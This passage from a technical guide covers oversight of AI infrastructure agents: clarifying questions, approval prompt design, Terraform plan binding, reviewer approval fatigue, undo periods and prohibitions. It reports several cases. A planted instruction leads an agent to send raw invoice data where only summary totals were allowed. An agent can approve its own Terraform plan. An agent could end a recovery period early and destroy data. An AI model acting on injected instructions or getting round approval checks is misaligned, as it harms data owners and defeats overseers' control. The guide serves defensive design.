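Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated how much answers would help by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would raise the share of runs that finished without breaking a restriction from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. An operator therefore can't count on an agent to ask about restrictions, and should instruct it to ask about them before particular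 actions, such as granting public access.

### What answers add

The most recent evidence on answers to agents' questions comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, for which each client had paid at least $4,000. Every agent was instructed to clarify the requirements with a simulated client before writing any code, so the results don't show whether it would have asked unprompted. For two of the models, the study also measured success when the agent had no contact with the client and when it had the full requirements.

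| Model | No contact | After asking | Full requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped the agents a great deal, but they still did much worse than when they received everything in writing. GPT-6 Astra had the best result after asking, at 67%. The agents also misunderstood some answers. When the researchers questioned them about requirements that the client had fully disclosed, they got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong, depending on the model. An infrastructure agent could guard against this by restating the answer in its proposed change, where the person who gave it can spot a mistake.

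### Asking too much

An agent can also waste people's time with unnecessary questions. With the $50 loss and p = 0.88, a question costs $20 to avoid an expected loss of $6. In Ambig-SWE, encouraging Llama 3.1 to ask made it question the user about more than 90% of the complete descriptions. *LHAW* (2026), which also tests agents on tasks with missing information, found that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

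Answering an agent's question is a greater burden when one person looks after several agents. Wang and colleagues count the interruption, the time to answer and the delay to the task as separate burdens. They show that no method that ranks each agent's question separately can always choose the right one to answer first, since every answer delays all the others. In simulations, their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, reduced the total burden by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. In these simulations, every answer was correct and the agents knew how likely each search was to succeed.

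Training can help a model find more of the missing facts with fewer wasted questions. Trinh and colleagues achieved this by rewarding a mid-sized model for useful questions and penalizing it for irrelevant or repeated ones. Training on database tasks also helped with code repairs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly bases its training on measurements of which missing information most harms a task.

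An operator who can't retrain a model can still reduce interruptions by having the agent group its questions. If an agent has to check fifteen unlabeled buckets that belong to the same team, it can send the team one list and ask which buckets hold only material meant for the public. The team still answers a simple question about each bucket but is interrupted only once.

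## Designing a confirmation that a person can judge

Questions and confirmations both make an agent stop and wait for a person. The agent asks a question to get a missing fact, such as who the files in a storage bucket are for. It asks for confirmation to get approval for one specific action before taking it, such as adding a policy that lets anyone read the new-site-images bucket. The agent can record the answer to a question and use it again in later tasks, but an approval covers a single change and lapses once the agent has made it.

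Asking "May I make this bucket public?" merges the two if nobody has yet established what the files are.

### What an approval request should contain

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the typical approval prompt in current products shows little more than a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The command that replaces a bucket's policy is no clearer, because the reader has to work out who will gain access.

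A request to change a bucket should give the reviewer six things.

- The resource, with its full name and account.
- Its owner and declared purpose, so that the reviewer can tell whether somebody else ought to decide.
- The change in effective access, meaning who can reach the files now and who could afterwards. The text of the new policy isn't enough, since removing a block can put an old grant back into force.
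- The data affected, especially anything that doesn't fit the declared purpose.
- Whether anyone can undo the change, and which effects would remain.
- The agent's reason for proposing it.

For the broken images, the request might look like this:

```
Change:          let anyone on the internet read new-site-images
Owner:           web team
Declared use:    images for the new site
Access now:      the company's own AWS account
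Access after:    anyone on the internet
Files:           212 pictures
                 1 spreadsheet, clients.xlsx (does not fit the declared use)
Undo:            the bucket can be closed again,
                 but nobody can recall copies made in the meantime
Agent's reason:  visitors' browsers can't load the images
```

The agent should write only the last entry. A separate program can fill in the others from the platform and the declarations, so a mistaken agent can't pass its mistake on to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution for a classifier, a model that decides in a person's place whether an action may run. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input because the agent could argue persuasively for a bad action. People can be persuaded too, so the reviewer should see the facts before the agent's reason.

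### Showing what earlier steps add up to

An accurate description of the next action can still leave out the fact that makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the attachment to a step several actions earlier.

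The same could happen with the website if the agent filled new-site-images by copying a folder from another team's private bucket. Making new-site-images public would then publish that team's files, and a person shown only the policy change would not know this.

Hossain and colleagues built an interface that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which. It shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact pending action, and one sentence that combines that action with the relevant history. The reviewer can open the events that sentence is based on. The reviewer has to compare the action with the instruction, because the interface doesn't label the action a violation.

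Researchers compared four versions of the request with 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instruction.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
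| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The further benefit of combining them was uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the two fullest versions did equally badly, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. One sentence may be too short to describe such a chain.

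Assembling the facts for reviewers also creates a risk that they will trust a wrong summary. In a separate test, the program behind the interface flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues argue that the screen should show where evidence is missing. If a program couldn't read fourteen of the files in a bucket, the request should include that number.

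### Binding the approval to the preview

An approval means little if the agent can run something else afterwards. The agent must therefore execute the same change that the person previewed and approved, and the approval should lapse if the target or the state of the system changes between the preview and the execution.

Terraform's saved plans do part of this. An engineer saves a plan to a file, inspects it with the show command, and passes the same file to the apply command. According to HashiCorp, Terraform then performs only the changes in the plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that the engineer cannot add planning options when applying the file, because it already contains Terraform's final decisions.

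Terraform also checks whether the plan is out of date. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that each snapshot of Terraform's state has a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a serial number, which rises with every new snapshot. The plan file records both. If an engineer makes a plan from snapshot 41 and a colleague applies another change that produces snapshot 42, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. It does so even if the colleague's change had nothing to do with the bucket, which is inconvenient but safe.

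This protection has two gaps. The serial number belongs to Terraform's own record, so it doesn't rise when somebody edits the bucket in the web console or uploads clients.xlsx after the review. The plan would still pass the check, even though the reviewer had approved opening a bucket that held only pictures.

Terraform also doesn't check whether anyone has reviewed a plan. According to HashiCorp, it "interprets the act of passing the plan file as the approval", so an agent that can run the apply command can approve its own plan.

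An operator can close most of both gaps with a small program around Terraform.

1. The program saves the plan and computes its fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It records the facts the reviewer will rely on, namely the bucket's policy, its public access blocks at every level, its label and its list of files.
3. A person reviews the request, and the program stores their name and the time with the fingerprint and the recorded facts.
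4. Just before execution, the program reads the same facts again. If anything differs, it cancels the approval and the agent has to prepare a new preview.
5. Only the program holds the credential that can apply the plan.

If colleagues upload pictures every few minutes, each upload would cancel an approval tied to an exact list of files. The operator could instead keep the approval valid when new pictures arrive but not when new spreadsheets do, or limit public access to the folder that the reviewer saw. A file could still arrive between the last check and the change, so it may be worth pausing uploads to sensitive buckets for a minute.

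### One word for opposite decisions

Some systems ask people to type something before an important change, on the theory that typing makes them think. The S3 console does this on the page that lists buckets with public access. The user types the same word, "confirm", to block all public access to a bucket or to archive the finding, which records that the access is intended. AWS's *Evaluating public and cross account access at scale with IAM Access Analyzer* describes both procedures.

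Requiring a person to type "confirm" prevents some accidents, since few people type seven letters by mistake. But everyone who wants to get past the box types the same word whether or not they understand the change, so typing it is not evidence that they do. It also doesn't show which of two opposite decisions the person had in mind. Someone who meant to close customer-exports but had opened the archive dialog would type "confirm" and leave customer-exports public.

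AWS gives the two buttons different names and lets users reverse either decision, so this mistake need not be permanent. The mistake matters more when an agent later treats the archived finding as evidence that a person wanted the access.

An operator designing a confirmation could ask for something that depends on the decision.

| What the person enters | Mistake it can catch | Mistake it misses |
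| --- | --- | --- |
| The word "confirm" | An accidental click | Choosing the wrong bucket or the wrong action |
| The bucket's name | Choosing the wrong bucket | A false belief about the files in the right bucket |
| Who the files are for | A change that conflicts with the files' purpose | An answer from someone who doesn't know the files |

Having the reviewer type the bucket's name helps when two buckets have similar names, although they can copy it from the screen without reading it. Whether public access is right depends on who the files are for, so the confirmation could ask the reviewer that directly. The choices could be "anyone on the internet", "customers", "staff" and "I don't know", with nothing selected in advance. If the reviewer chooses "customers" on a request to open the bucket to everyone, the program should stop the change and point out the conflict.

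Including a question in the confirmation lets the person's answer contradict their approval. The argument for this design rests on logic, and a trial might show that people soon learn which answer gets them through. The agent must also be unable to answer the question itself, so the question can't be a text box in a browser that the agent controls.

### How often people approve out of habit

An earlier Anthropic post reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands that users should accept.

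The August post also reports an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

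Anthropic was using this result to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and engineers might be more careful with their company's systems. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people tiring of prompts, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers already missed about five in six dangerous commands early in the session, before they had seen many prompts.

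Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

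| Action beyond the task | Approved when asked about everything | Approved when their own rule was "ask" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The second group saw fewer prompts, about 11 per person compared with 18 in the first group, but approved a larger share of the actions they should have refused. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so the most cautious answers are missing from the second group's results. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that people will judge well once they see fewer prompts.

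Smaller studies suggest why people approve so readily. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away, and only 3 said they read the prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a preference. For example, an agent shouldn't conclude from twenty quick approvals that its operator likes public buckets.

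Security researchers found the same pattern before there were agents. Hossain and colleagues summarize three of the older studies. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell reported that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing Android apps. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

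Confirmation design may also explain why, in Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but plans may also need changing more often, for reasons of taste as well as safety. Either way, a plan describes a whole piece of work in terms the operator can recognize. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* similarly ranks plans and before-and-after comparisons as the most informative things to show a reviewer.

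### What a careless reviewer costs

The rule for when to ask, in its simplest form, assumed that a question costs q and gets a correct answer. For a confirmation, let r be the probability that the reviewer approves an exposure they should refuse. The expected loss from asking is then

q + (1 − p)rL

where p is again the probability that public access is wanted and L the loss from a wrong exposure. Take the earlier values (p at 0.88235, L at $100,000, q at $20 and a $500 loss for wrongly leaving the bucket closed) and a reviewer who misses half of the wrong exposures. The three options then compare as follows.

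```
Open without asking:    0.11765 × 100,000             ≈ $11,765
Ask for confirmation:   20 + 0.11765 × 0.5 × 100,000  ≈ $5,902
Leave closed:           0.88235 × 500                 ≈ $441
```

The confirmation halves the expected loss from opening the bucket, but the expected loss from leaving it closed is still about thirteen times smaller. Asking is better only if r is below about 0.036, which means the reviewer catches more than 96 of every 100 wrong exposures.

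Nobody in the recent experiments came close to that.

| Reviewers | Wrong approvals | Expected loss from asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | $10,200 |
| Yan, participants with their own "ask" rules | 66.8% | $7,900 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55.0% | $6,500 |
| Yan, participants asked about everything | 40.3% | $4,800 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence in one sentence | 24.2% | $2,900 |

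These rates come from coding commands, office tasks and a simulated assistant, so they can't be used to predict how an engineer would judge a storage bucket. An experienced owner looking at a list of their own files could do far better, but even the best rate in the table is nearly seven times too high.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never refuses a change that should go ahead. With the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers refused 14.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, asking would cost about $63 more, and r would have to be below about 0.03.

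A better way to make confirmation worthwhile is to raise p first. If the resource owner has answered a question about the files, and a scan has found only pictures, p might rise to 0.99. Leaving the bucket closed would then have an expected loss of $495, and confirmation would be better as long as r was below 0.475. At the 24.2% rate, asking would cost about $262. The question prevents most of the mistakes, and the confirmation catches some of the rest.

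A second check will catch fewer mistakes if the person who gave the first answer also does the check, since an owner tends to repeat a mistake. Another person should do the second check, or it should at least include evidence that wasn't used for the first answer, such as the list of files.

An operator can measure r instead of guessing it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes showing reviewers harmless test requests that contain a material error, and blocking each one before it can take effect. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject requests. To be 95% sure that r is below 0.036, a company would need more than 80 such tests without a wrong approval. If p has already reached 0.99, five tests in a row without one would be enough to show that r is below 0.475.

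Careful review also takes time that someone has to plan for. The developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) mostly found supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload fell. The study advises managers to count this supervision as part of the job.

### When undo works better than approval

A confirmation relies on somebody noticing a mistake before it happens. People often notice a mistaken deletion afterward, because a website stops working or a report comes back empty. If the data still exists at that point, the team can restore it.

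Railway adopted this approach after the PocketOS deletion. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced the 48-hour recovery period for volumes deleted through its API. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", and adds that Railway now delays deleting backups too.

Suppose the permanent loss of a volume costs $100,000 and a temporary outage costs $2,000. If the team notices 95% of wrong deletions within a 48-hour recovery period, the expected loss from each one is $2,000 plus 5% of $100,000, or $7,000. With no recovery period and a confirmation with r at 0.5, the expected loss is $50,000 for each wrong deletion the agent proposes. Using both the confirmation and the recovery period reduces it to $3,500.

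The recovery period has to fit how people use the data. With a two-day period, a volume deleted on a Friday evening would be gone by Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. If a company opens an archive only once a quarter, it might not notice the deletion until long after the period had ended. The agent's credential also must not let it end the period early, or it could remove the last copy while trying to free up space.

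Closing an exposed bucket doesn't delete the copies strangers have already made, so any delay has to come before the agent opens it. The agent could announce that it will open new-site-images the next morning and tell the owner, the operator and the security team how to object. This helps if one of them reads the message. But if the bucket opened automatically when nobody replied, an owner on vacation would count as having agreed, and r would be close to one for that owner. The agent should wait for an explicit yes.

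Closing a bucket is better suited to a short trial. If nobody knows whether anything depends on analytics-staging, the team could block public access for an hour and watch for broken pages. Reopening the bucket would restore them, but the trial would miss a program that reads it once a month.

### Choosing between confirmation, delay and prohibition

The choice depends mainly on whether a person can judge the action from what the request shows, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

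| Action | Suitable control | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a bucket's settings | None | It changes nothing |
| Open a bucket that its owner has declared public | Confirmation with the list of files | The owner can judge it, but nobody can recall copies |
| Open a bucket with no declaration | A question first, then confirmation | The deciding fact is missing |
| Open a bucket labeled "pii" | Prohibition | It contradicts the declaration |
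| Switch off the whole account's public access blocks | Prohibition | No single task justifies it, and no reviewer can check every bucket |
| Delete a production volume | Confirmation and a recovery period | The team will probably notice the loss in time to restore the data |
| Delete a test volume | A recovery period | A prompt would cost more attention than the mistake |
| End a recovery period early | Prohibition | It removes the protection that the other controls rely on |

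A prohibition here applies only to the agent, so a person can still make the change. Malik and colleagues describe this arrangement in Microsoft's cloud network, where agents hand configuration changes to playbooks. The elevated access for those changes lasts at most eight hours. Some production changes need approval from several people, and agents can't start those requests. Anthropic's classifier is similarly designed never to approve sending data outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

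Operators shouldn't expect individual users to set these prohibitions. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Choosing "ask" feels cautious when someone writes the rule, but it postpones the decision until they are busier. The security team should decide in advance which actions no ordinary request could justify, and enforce those limits through credentials.

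When a rule forbids an agent from acting, the agent can still prepare the work for a person. For the broken images, it could report that the account blocks public access, attach the list of files, and propose serving the images through the company's existing CloudFront distribution. The operator could then fix the website without opening the bucket, and would learn about clients.xlsx before CloudFront could serve it to anyone.
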